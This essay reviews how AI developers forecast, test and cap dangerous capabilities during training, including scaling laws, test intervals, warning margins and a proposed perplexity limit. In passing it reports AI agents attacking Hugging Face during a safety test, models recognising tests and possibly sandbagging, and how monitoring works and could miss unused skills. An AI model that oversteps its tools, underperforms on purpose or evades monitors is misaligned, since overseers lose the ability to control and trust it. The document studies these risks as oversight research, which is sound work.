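These checks covered only compute ranges that appeared in both periods. They show that a forecast can stay accurate through several months of progress, but not that it can predict the capability of a model larger than any in the data. The boundary also leaves out how much compute went into RL, so a developer cannot use it to estimate what another month of RL would add. If the chess results of Shen and colleagues carry over to larger models, this omission matters more as compute budgets grow.

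### Looking for a skill before it appears

All of the methods so far extend a trend, so they can't be used when every existing model scores at the level of chance. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, created a trend by fine-tuning weak models on examples of a task. The fine-tuned models began to score above chance at a higher loss, and so earlier in pretraining, than models without fine-tuning. With more examples, this happened even earlier.

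They describe the score as flat until the loss falls to a turning point T, and then as rising in a straight line. They repeat the fine-tuning with different numbers of examples, D, and fit the turning points with

T(D) = k(log D)^α + c

The final step is to extend this curve down to the few examples in an ordinary prompt, to estimate the loss at which a model should acquire the skill without special training.

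Snell and colleagues fitted the curve to versions of a 3-billion-parameter model that scored near chance, then checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four benchmarks, the predicted turning point was within 0.1 nats of the true one (a nat is the unit of loss). To test how early they could predict the turning point, they removed the stronger versions from the fit. The method still worked with 4.3 times less compute than the skill required on MMLU and 3.9 times less on GSM8K, but only 2.3 and 1.9 times less on two other language tests.

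They also tried the method on APPS, a harder coding test, where the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16% of problems. They predicted that the skill would appear at around 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody can check this, because Meta did not train a model of that size on the same data. A tolerance of 0.1 nats can still be coarse, since the predicted turning point was only about 0.15 nats beyond the 70-billion-parameter model but corresponded to a model more than four times as large.

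Another approach is to measure very low success rates by giving the model many more attempts. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts. On a test of a hundred such problems, with one attempt at each, it will score zero 99.9% of the time. If a larger model then scores 10%, the skill may seem to have appeared suddenly. PassUntil, a method Hu and colleagues introduced in 2023, keeps sampling until the model has succeeded once or twice, then divides the number of successes by the number of attempts. With up to 100,000 attempts per problem, they measured success rates of around one in 100,000 and found steady improvement in models that ordinary tests would have scored at zero.

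From these rates they predicted the HumanEval result of a 2.4-billion-parameter model before training it, with a deviation of 0.05%. The method takes a lot of compute on hard tasks, and it does not yet work on multiple-choice tests, where a guess is often right. On some tasks, improvement sped up with model size, so the standard scaling law no longer fitted. On those tasks, a developer who extended the trend from the smallest models would underestimate the large model's capability. In a safety forecast, an underestimate is more dangerous than an overestimate.

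Very low rates matter in their own right, because people may use a released model millions of times. If a behaviour has a chance p of occurring in each independent attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

When p is one in 100,000, a thousand attempts give about a 1% chance of seeing the behaviour, and a million make it almost certain. A test team could easily miss something that users then encounter every day. Extrapolating from a small number of attempts to a large one can therefore give an early warning without needing a larger model. In practice p varies between problems, so researchers fit a curve to measured results instead of using a single rate. The Apple team fitted one to HumanEval results from smaller training budgets and up to 32 attempts. Its predictions for larger budgets or more attempts were off by 2.8 points on average.

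### How many tasks follow a predictable trend

The most direct attack on this view comes from Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They went back to an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling and examined its 46 tasks one at a time. Only 18 of them, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, showed no trend, were very noisy, or stayed flat and then shot up. (Whether such sudden rises are real or come from the scoring is a separate dispute.)

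The trends also depended on the experimental set-up. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in one research group's set-up but followed a predictable trend in another's. On CoQA, a reading test, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which of two training datasets seemed better. A seemingly minor technical choice could therefore make a two-step forecast wrong.

Defenders of forecasting have several answers. Lourie and colleagues counted a task as predictable only if its scores followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. An S-shaped rise would fail that criterion, but the Apple law can describe it. Some irregularity comes from poor measurement. BoolQ scores showed no trend in one set-up because the models' losses were too similar, but a trend appeared in another set-up with a wider range of losses. On multiple-choice tests, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities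 of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the difficulty to the probability that models assign to the wrong options. A model can become more confident in the right answer and still choose a wrong one whose probability has risen even more. Open-ended tests avoid this problem, and according to Schaeffer and colleagues, none of the 46 tasks was open-ended.

Lourie and colleagues accept that better techniques may overcome the difficulties, and NeuNeu's results suggest that some of the irregular tasks can be predicted by other means. But a developer still has to establish that a particular task scales predictably before relying on a forecast of it, as Lourie and colleagues advise. This is very hard for a dangerous ability that no model yet has. Forecasting several related skills that can already be measured would help, but only if the dangerous ability depends on them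 in a known way.

### When the training recipe changes

A scaling law describes one way of training. If the developer changes the data, the model's design or the order of the training stages, the old constants may no longer apply. For example, when the Apple team trained a second set of models only on ordinary web text, the law still fitted eight general tests well, but the models scored no better than chance on code and maths.

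One reply is that a developer knows its own recipe and can rerun the small experiments with the new one. OpenAI did something like this for GPT-4, training its small models by the same method as the large one. Some changes also matter less than others. Lourie and colleagues' 2026 paper draws on earlier evidence that models pretrained on the same data have the same capabilities if their loss is the same, even if their size, design or settings differ. A developer that changes only the architecture can then keep using loss to predict capability.

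This reply works best for changes made before the small runs. A faithful small-scale copy of the K2 run would have to include its mid-run change of data and every later stage, and some of those stages may not work on a small model. A change of data also breaks the link between loss and capability that the reply depends on, which is also a problem for any common limit based on perplexity. Improved methods can raise capability without more compute, as the maths boundary shows, so a forecast may be out of date by the time the run ends.

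### Small models and easy tests

The published evidence comes mostly from models far below the frontier. The largest run in the Apple study used about 4 × 10²² FLOP, roughly a fiftieth of the compute used to pretrain the largest K2 model. That K2 model also uses only a fraction of its parameters on each token, a design that the Apple team did not test. The benchmarks are mainly school maths, short programs and general-knowledge questions. None of them resembles breaking into a network over several days, which requires combining many skills.

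The results also reach very different distances, and the longest reach belongs to the easiest kinds of target.

| Work | What it predicts | Compute of the target relative to the largest model used | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Loss on internal code | At least 10,000 times | High, no figure given |
| OpenAI | Coding problems that small models sometimes solve | At least 1,000 times | High, except on the easiest group |
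| Schaeffer and colleagues | Maths problems, up to 100 attempts | About 100 times | About 10% error in the negative log pass rate |
| Krajewski and colleagues | Scores on twelve benchmarks | Up to 6.7 times | 2.0 points average error |
| Snell and colleagues | When a skill first appears | 1.9 to 4.3 times | Within 0.1 nats of loss |

The best answer to this objection is that GPT-4 was a frontier model when OpenAI made its forecasts. Large developers can also run far more small experiments than a university can, and may have better forecasts than any they have published. A forecast can also be useful without covering a thousandfold increase in compute. A developer that increases compute in small steps only needs to forecast the next step, and a method that works at four times the compute could more than cover a doubling.

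That makes forecasting more plausible for planning the next run than for planning the next several years. Even for the next run, outsiders cannot judge a developer's private forecasts unless the developer records them in advance. OpenAI registered its HumanEval predictions before GPT-4 finished training, and wrote that it hoped to do the same for a range of capabilities before future large runs began. Published forecasts of dangerous abilities, with uncertainty ranges and the actual results, would support this view much more strongly than another close fit to school maths scores.

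## Second view: test the model at short intervals and keep a margin

Testing the model during training captures the effects of any data changes, faults or lucky discoveries that were absent from the small runs used to make a forecast. People who favour frequent testing agree that forecasts help with planning, but don't think they can replace tests. If the developer tests often enough, the model can change little between tests, so the developer only has to forecast the next short stretch of training. It can then strengthen its safeguards, or stop training, while the current safeguards are still adequate.

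Tests can also cover abilities that the published forecasts leave out. For example, a developer can give a hacking test to any checkpoint that can use the necessary tools. Checkpoint scores contain error and may understate the finished model's ability, so the developer has to act while the measured score is still some way below the real threshold.

### How wide the margin has to be

Suppose a developer wants stronger safeguards in place before a model's time horizon reaches 40 hours. (A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need.) If time horizons double every four months, they grow by a factor of 2^(t/4) over t months, which is about 2.8 in six months and 1.7 in three.

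With six-monthly checks, a model measured at 14 hours today could be just short of 40 hours at the next check, so the developer has to respond at 14 hours. If the safeguards take two months to build, the developer has to respond even earlier.

| Time between checks | Growth between checks | Alarm level if safeguards are ready | Alarm level if they take two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 2.8 times | 14 hours | 10 hours |
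| Three months | 1.7 times | 24 hours | 17 hours |
| One month | 1.2 times | 34 hours | 24 hours |
| Continuous | None | 40 hours | 28 hours |

Testing every three months instead of every six lets the developer keep a much smaller margin. Moving from monthly to continuous testing reduces the margin much less, because the two months of preparation already account for most of it. A developer willing to stop training while it builds the safeguards can leave those two months out of the margin for that model, although users may still find better ways to use the version they have.

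This kind of trend describes successive leading models, not progress within a single training run. A run starts with a model that can do nothing useful and may reach the frontier within weeks or months, so a whole run could fit between two quarterly checks. Calendar intervals suit a series of models or gradual improvements to a finished one, but during a run the developer has to schedule tests by training steps or compute.

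### The intervals companies chose

The first company policies set numerical intervals for testing. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) committed the company to testing before, during and after training, as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major advance in algorithms. OpenAI would also act on forecasts. In one of the framework's example scenarios, staff discover a much better prompting technique, and their new estimates suggest that a model will reach the highest risk level in cybersecurity within six months, once its training ends. OpenAI would then halt that model's training until it had measures in place to reduce the risk.

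In 2025, Anthropic required a comprehensive assessment of a model once it had four times the effective compute of the last fully assessed model, or once six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. It counted those improvements in calendar time because it had no good measure of how much they add. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, quotes the rule in its comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

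The calendar limit was originally three months. Anthropic explains in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that this schedule led teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough tests and better methods. The October 2024 revision that lengthened the interval also dropped a required sixfold buffer, on the grounds that evaluation science was not yet advanced enough to determine how large a buffer should be. A sixfold buffer would have suited a fourfold step between tests, because a model just outside the buffer at one test would still be a factor of 1.5 below the threshold at the next.

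Google DeepMind's wording was looser by February 2025, when the company said it intended to evaluate its most powerful models "regularly". Some companies outside the leading three kept definite intervals. According to METR, the South Korean company Naver aimed to test every quarter, or sooner if performance had risen sixfold, and Microsoft committed to an initial check during pretraining and at least every six months.

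Test intervals based on compute can leave long stretches of a run untested. Under a twofold rule, a developer that tests halfway through a run need not test again until the end. In the K2 run, that gap would have covered about 7.5 trillion tokens of pretraining, and the team kept about 47 checkpoints from that period that it could have evaluated. Under a fourfold rule, the last three quarters of the run could pass without a test.

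Mid-training then increased the K2 model's token count by only about an eighth, far too little to trigger either rule if the developer counts raw compute. Yet mid-training produced the large gain on GPQA Diamond. Effective compute would include such a gain, but only after a test had measured it, so the developer cannot use effective compute to decide when to test.

### What the current texts require during training

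Among the three leading developers, the only fixed intervals that remain are calendar deadlines for reports. Under the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers every publicly deployed model, plus models in internal use that could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those already covered. If such an internal model appears between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of recognising the greater risk. It must also publish one when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any it has analysed. These duties apply only to models in use, and the policy no longer requires Anthropic to test a model in training after a set number of FLOP.

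OpenAI has also dropped its twofold rule. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out two capability levels. At "High", a model could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deployment. At "Critical", a model could open up new routes to severe harm, and the *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. METR quotes a promise to choose "an appropriate checkpoint" for assessment if forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before release. A developer that makes no such forecast has no fixed date for assessing the model.

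A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), explains how the company meets Californian and European rules. It says that OpenAI "may" assess risks during development but must run a set of tests before deployment. In August 2026, after its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would revise the Preparedness Framework to bring together its safeguards for training and deployment.

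Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) ties checks to stages of development. The company fully assesses a new frontier model before its first outside release. For later versions, it looks for meaningful changes in capability on checkpoints at the end of a post-training run, and may add lighter versions of its tests for dangerous abilities. Reaching a critical level does not automatically stop training. The company must judge the security around the model to be adequate, but it requires the other safeguards only for release and, in some cases, for high-risk internal use.

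The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a general duty to test during training. Companies that sign it must run "lighter-touch" evaluations at suitable trigger points throughout a model's life. They can define these points by time, training compute, stage of development or other measures, so a company could test at every doubling of compute or at the end of each stage. They must also complete a full assessment at least before putting the model on the market. For their most capable models on the market, companies must send the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months.

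California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they specify. Like the European six-month rule, this is a reporting deadline, and a company can meet it without testing the model at any particular point in training.

### Warning levels in place of intervals

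As the testing intervals became looser, developers relied more on warning levels. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" designed to show when a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. These work like the alarm level in the 40-hour example, but the company does not publish a growth rate that outsiders could use to calculate them. If progress speeds up, it may test more often or move the threshold. In April 2026 it also introduced lower "tracked" levels for some risks, to catch significant dangers that appear before the critical ones.

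OpenAI has kept a margin by treating models as past a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. It also treats the result of any single attempt to elicit a model's abilities as a lower bound. In August 2026 the company decided that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and it therefore extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. Such a rule is useful because poor tests make the developer more cautious. It can also be burdensome, because a developer with weak tests will be unable to rule out much.

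### A mathematical model of late detection

Frequent tests help only if they can detect the ability in question. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model this mathematically in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. They place dangerous abilities on a single scale and estimate how dangerous a system is by the highest level that any test has detected. In their model, a system cannot pass a test above its true level, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

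How far it falls short depends on the detection rate, k, which measures how good the tests are at each level of danger. If k is constant, the estimate ends up about 1/k below the truth on average. Once a system is x units past a threshold, the chance that no test has yet shown the crossing is

e^(−kx)

In the first illustration, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is at 5, and systems become one unit more dangerous at each time step. One developer's tests have four times the detection rate of the other's; the published results imply rates of 2 and 0.5. The better tests detect that a system has crossed the threshold half a time step later on average, and the weaker tests take about one and a half. The weaker tests have an 8% chance of not detecting it before the system reaches the top of the scale.

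Bova and colleagues then suppose that nobody has had the resources to write good tests for levels above 6, so the detection rate above that level falls to 0.1. The developer with weaker tests now has a 40% chance of missing the crossing altogether. The other developer's chance is about 10%, because its good tests had one full step in which to detect the crossing. If the threshold itself is above the levels that have good tests, both developers miss the crossing more than 80% of the time.

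In the model, the result of a test carries over from one system to the next, so new information comes only from new tests or tests that were previously too hard. A developer that tests twice as often with the same questions will therefore learn little once its systems have passed them all. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the effort between tests near the present level and tests of much more severe dangers. A developer's estimate falls further and further behind if it tests only near the present level, but a developer that tests only for the more severe dangers may see no upward trend until the threshold is close.

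They also simulate a case in which competition cuts spending on new tests as AI systems become more valuable. The estimate is accurate at first because of the early investment, but it suddenly falls far behind when systems outgrow the tests. A good record in the early years could therefore give developers false confidence just before the method fails.

All the numbers are invented for illustration. Bova and colleagues looked at published evaluations and concluded that real detection rates would be difficult to work out from them. Their model also leaves out false alarms, which would matter to a developer deciding whether to stop an expensive run.

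### Testing more often as a run advances

Hillebrandt (2023), in *When training AI, we should escalate the frequency of capability tests*, proposes a schedule that avoids the long final gap between tests under a compute rule. The developer would first train with far less compute than the current frontier model used, then pause and test. If a new method had already made the model better than the old frontier model at, say, 10¹⁹ FLOP, the full run would probably overshoot, and the developer could stop. Otherwise training would continue, with automatic tests at shorter and shorter intervals as the run approached the level of the previous frontier model. He suggests shortening the intervals exponentially after 10²² FLOP.

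Software would stop the run automatically if scores departed from their earlier trend, or if early results suggested that the model would end up far past the frontier. The developer would decide in advance how strong the statistical evidence of a break must be, to avoid stopping for every random fluctuation. A sudden break could also mean that the model had been deliberately underperforming, which would be another reason to stop.

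The schedule puts most of the tests where a mistake would do the most harm. But its figures are out of date, including the absolute limit of 10²⁶ FLOP that Hillebrandt also wanted, which he based on how he expected scores on a general benchmark to rise. A modern version would have to use measured capability to decide when to start testing more often, since better methods reach a given level with less compute. It would also need a separate rule for post-training, where capability can rise quickly with little extra compute.

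### Cost, exposure and sudden gains

Anthropic's experience with three-month assessments shows that thorough tests take time, and that staff who are always preparing the next round cannot improve the tests. Costs are also rising. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* describes a request for a harder cybersecurity benchmark based on serious, unpublished software flaws. According to Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and he would be bidding against governments for it.

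Most current policies deal with this through two levels of testing. Developers run quick automated tests often, and a marked change in the results triggers slower, expert-led tests. OpenAI built a set of automated evaluations for this purpose in 2025, because by then it could improve its reasoning models without a major new training run. This makes frequent testing practical, but the automated tests have to detect changes in the right abilities. A developer that relied on MMLU, where K2's score barely changed during mid-training, might never have run the expert-led tests.

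Delay is harder to avoid. In August 2026 OpenAI paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned run while it trained and tested smaller ones. It reported that the new security work brought great expense and delay to its research, and estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computation being monitored. Little of this burden came from the capability tests themselves. Most came from OpenAI's response to a warning, and any developer that takes its own margins seriously must expect similar delay and expense from time to time.

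Testing can also create the danger it is meant to detect. To find out whether a model can break into computers, evaluators have to give it tools and a target. OpenAI's models carried out the attack on Hugging Face during a safety test. Testing strong models more often gives them more chances to cause harm, so a developer has to secure the test environment before shortening the interval. It can also start with tests that need no tools, and give the model more powerful tools only when its results are low enough to make that safe.

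A skill could appear within a single interval under any schedule, but a shorter interval limits how much more training the model receives before the developer notices. Frequent checkpoints also let the developer go back to the last harmless version and study what changed. If the model can do harm before release, however, testing it the next morning may be too late.

Continuous monitoring covers part of that gap. In RL runs and evaluations that involve tools, OpenAI now applies detectors to every token that its stronger models produce. Automated investigators review suspicious activity, and the most serious cases then go to staff. Staff are expected to pause the run unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Such a system looks for bad conduct, and could catch a model using a new skill. It would miss a skill that the model had but did not use, so the developer would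 still need capability tests to find it.

### Who sets the margin

At present, the company that wants to finish the run also decides how close to a threshold it may go.

Anthropic's 2025 policy required an ordinary model to be "sufficiently far away" from the capability thresholds unless stronger safeguards were in place, but did not specify a distance. Google DeepMind can respond to an alert by raising the alert threshold if it judges the risks acceptable and the critical level still distant. That may be right when a warning test has turned out to be too easy, but outsiders would find it hard to tell such a correction from a convenient excuse.

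Critics have made this complaint about both of the other companies' frameworks. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a response to the 2025 version, argues that the document commits OpenAI to little because its sections on safeguards mostly do not state how much assurance the safeguards must provide. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new tracked levels but finds that the company still relies on its own judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

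The companies can fairly answer that a precise number would be arbitrary while the science is immature, and that relying on judgement sometimes makes them more cautious, as with Astra. But a company could keep its flexibility and still publish the margin it has chosen, the growth it expects before the next test and, later, the actual growth. Outsiders could see whether its margins had been wide enough.

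### Outside testers during training

Outside testers have mostly examined models shortly before release, and under poor conditions. Some testers told Axios in July 2026 that they now had days with a model where they once had weeks. They often share one connection with a cap on its use, which rules out large tests. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, says these problems arise because companies give access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them.

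Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that release is no longer the important barrier to harm. If so, outsiders need access to checkpoints during the training run. Chan agrees that earlier testing would help, but warns that it does not solve the problem of containing a model much more capable than the people who built the container.

According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed in September 2026 to embedded third-party evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that month that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators working inside a company could test successive checkpoints during training instead of waiting for the finished model. Their usefulness will depend on which checkpoints they can test, whether they may publish their findings, and whether anyone must act on them.

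Anthropic's July 2026 policy contains some of the protections that such evaluators would need. Its outside reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company. They see Risk Reports with almost nothing removed and can publish their criticisms. But the policy requires a full review only in limited circumstances, chiefly when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The reviewers also assess a written report, and the training run it describes may be over by the time they read it.

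## Third view: agree limits before the capabilities are known

Testers can only find abilities they think to look for, and forecasters can only predict an ability if they have a trend to extend. Supporters of the third view expect the most important new abilities to be ones that nobody thought to test for and that showed no earlier trend. They therefore want the common limit to apply to something developers can track throughout training, even though nobody can say in advance which abilities will result.

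Jakub Pachocki makes this case in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI published on 22 November 2026. He describes a large language model as a compressor, because the better a program predicts a text, the less space it needs to store that text. In his simplified account, pretraining creates a model's intelligence, including abilities that are hard to predict. Prompting, fine-tuning and RL then draw those abilities out. If that is right, a measure of pretraining tracks the stage of training that creates the hard-to-predict abilities.

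### What log-perplexity measures

As a model reads a text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. The negative natural logarithms are 0.22, 0.69 and 2.30, so the loss, which is their average, is 1.07. Perplexity is e raised to that power, or about 2.9, which means the model's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice between 2.9 equally likely tokens. Most of the loss comes from the third token because the model gave it such a low probability.

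OpenAI calculates its figures on its own internal code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the test data as a fixed snapshot that the company keeps out of training. Pachocki chose this data because OpenAI relies most on these figures to judge pretraining progress. He accepts that code is a poor guide to the general abilities of older models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of their training data.

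The third column below converts each value into a typical probability for the correct token, assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability | Abilities Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Transformative work in cybersecurity and mathematics |
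| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown |

These differences look small because they are averages for a single token. Lowering the loss by 0.01 makes a 1,000-token file e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times more probable. Even so, nobody could have worked out from these numbers alone that research mathematics would begin at about 0.76, where Pachocki places it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI on his blog thezvi, quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would fall where on this scale.

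### The proposed limit

Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70. He does not know what they will be, and says developers may not be testing for them today. He also expects models to become better at recognising tests, and current methods of checking their alignment to become less reliable. Testing more often would not solve either problem.

He is particularly concerned about AI systems that improve pretraining itself. Deep learning researchers have sometimes missed simple ideas for years, so a capable model might find many of them in a short time. A limit on loss would apply whether people or AI systems had found the improvement. Boaz Barak, also of OpenAI, describes the worry as a loop in which clever ideas lower the loss, and models with a lower loss are better at finding clever ideas. The losses of OpenAI's models already fell steeply in 2026. Pachocki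 attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and to a lesser extent to automation, although AI made meaningful contributions to the design of the newest models.

Pachocki wants a standard that sets a first limit on development, in a measure the industry can track across companies, and a concrete achievement that developers must reach before they go further. The achievement could be a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misconduct in the reasoning a model writes out. Later limits would follow the same pattern. He also wants shared rules for testing models in the expected window, and for people to have tried to find holes in the developers' safety arguments by the time anyone first uses such a model.

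The window is separate from the limit. PYMNTS notes that Pachocki set no first limit and no date. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), which relays Reuters, the proposal also leaves open what the milestone is, how anyone would measure it and who would verify it. These gaps matter as much as the missing number, because a vague milestone would let a developer in a hurry announce that it has reached it and a cautious regulator deny that anyone ever has.

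Pachocki went further on enforcement in an earlier essay, *An Alien Mind*. He wanted voluntary commitments to become mandatory standards enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies, according to Mink in *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*.

### Comparing one developer with another

Pachocki lists four weaknesses of perplexity as a shared measure. The first is that developers use different training data and test sets. They also use different tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens. If a tokenizer makes longer tokens, the model makes fewer but harder predictions, so its loss per token goes up even if it predicts the text equally well.

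Bits per byte avoids this by dividing the total loss by the length of the original text in bytes, which is the same for everyone:

bits per byte = (L × number of tokens) / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

The ln 2 converts from natural logarithms to bits. Suppose one tokenizer divides a 1,000-byte text into 250 tokens, and a model has a loss of 0.80 per token. Its total loss is 200, or 0.29 bits per byte. A second model divides the same text into 200 tokens and has a loss of 1.00 per token. Its loss per token is 25% higher, but its total is also 200, so the two models predict the text equally well.

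Microsoft has already compared one of its models directly with one of OpenAI's. With OpenAI's permission, it tested MAI-Base-2 on OpenAI's data and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The two figures can be compared without conversion because Microsoft uses the same tokenizer as OpenAI. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, called the access to OpenAI's test data a special case and said that comparisons across the industry might need bits per byte and other test sets.

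Bits per byte corrects only for the tokenizer. If one company trains heavily on code and another on novels, a test made of code will still favour the first company's model. Anthropic has since published its own loss curve, but each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that readers can therefore compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights. An industry limit would need common test texts that no developer had trained on. An outside body would probably have to hold them and replace them if they leaked.

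Even comparisons between one company's models can be inaccurate. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If GPT-4o's tokens are longer, the published figures understate the progress between the two models. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the whole curve's shape may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, partly because OpenAI acknowledges that it has little held-out data.

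### Where to put the limit

Two other weaknesses that Pachocki lists make it hard to choose a number. Nobody directly cares about perplexity, so a value such as 0.70 has no meaning until someone has seen what models at that level can do. A model can also predict a common mistake very well, so low perplexity does not prove accuracy, as Google DeepMind researchers quoted by PYMNTS warn.

The irreducible loss, or floor, is also unknown. As models approach it, each small reduction in loss will correspond to a larger gain in intelligence. Depending on the floor, the same limit on loss could be one training run away or several generations away. Suppose a developer's model has a loss of 0.76, the limit is 0.69, and the removable part of the loss is inversely proportional to effective compute to the power of 0.15, as in the earlier invented example. If the floor is 0.30, the removable part has to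 fall from 0.46 to 0.39, which takes about 3 times as much effective compute. If the floor is 0.60, it has to fall from 0.16 to 0.09, which takes about 46 times as much.

Defenders can reply that the limit is meant to make developers stop before a region nobody has explored and show that their safeguards are ready for surprises, so it doesn't have to mark the exact point where danger begins. That is reasonable for a first limit, but developers would be relying on luck if a dangerous ability appeared just above it. Successive limits would also have to be closer together as the loss neared the floor.

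### Capability gains that leave the loss unchanged

The fourth weakness is the most serious. Loss does not capture advances made outside pretraining, and OpenAI's figures suggest that those advances can be very large. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, although they are nearly three years apart. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

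Mowshowitz still thinks the measure is useful, and he urged Anthropic to publish its own figures. Anthropic had said it preferred capability tests, but he complained that it had not named a concrete measure to use instead. He feared that legal restrictions after the company's stock-market listing might prevent publication until 14 December.

Anthropic answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool, such as for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but argues that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The Chinese technology site IT之家 gives the figures behind his argument in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. They compare OpenAI's published losses with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many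 benchmarks into one score.

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, on a smaller scale, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their AECI scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

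Pachocki's two-stage account offers a partial defence. If RL mostly draws out what pretraining has created, then a limit on pretraining also limits what RL can achieve. The chess experiments of Shen and colleagues give this some support, because longer pretraining made later RL more productive. But RL may still be able to achieve a great deal within that limit. Three years after GPT-4, developers were still finding new abilities at nearly the same loss. A safeguard has to deal with an ability however the model acquired it.

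OpenAI's models reached lower loss and got better at mathematics in 2026, but this correlation does not settle the question in Pachocki's favour either, because much else improved too, including post-training. Mowshowitz accepts Pachocki's account of events and asks how much of the improvement the lower loss caused. To find out, a developer could apply the same post-training to base models with different losses, and different amounts of post-training to one base model. If lower loss accounted for most of the new abilities, the case for a loss limit would be much stronger.

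### What a loss limit would catch, and how to game it

A limit on loss would still have several advantages over other measures. Larger runs, better data and better algorithms can all lower the loss, so a developer could not avoid the limit by using better methods instead of more chips. Staff can measure loss on a checkpoint without giving the model tools or a target to attack. It is probably also harder for a model to hide its ability, because evaluators need only the probabilities it gives to ordinary text, not its willingness to attempt a dangerous task.

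Ajeya Cotra of METR calls perplexity a natural measure to track and to base limits on. A colleague who posts as Tenobrus, speaking in a personal capacity, is unsure that it is the right measure for setting the pace of development. Tenobrus still considers it much better than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently.

Gaming would be a serious problem because a limit reverses the usual incentive. Developers have always wanted a low loss, but a developer close to a limit would want its loss to look high, which is much easier to arrange. It could cut the probability of every plausible token by a tenth and spread the remainder over tokens that almost never occur. This adds −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, to the loss, so a loss of 0.70 would appear as 0.805. The ranking of the model's most likely tokens would barely change, and the model would be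 just as capable in use. An auditor with access to the model would probably spot such a crude trick.

Subtler methods would be harder to police. A developer could exclude anything resembling the test text from its training data. It could also stop the official pretraining run just short of the limit, then continue next-token prediction and call it mid-training. Any rule would therefore have to cover every checkpoint and specify how to measure each one. Kaplan expects Goodhart's law to apply to loss, meaning that loss would become a less reliable measure once people had a reason to manipulate it.

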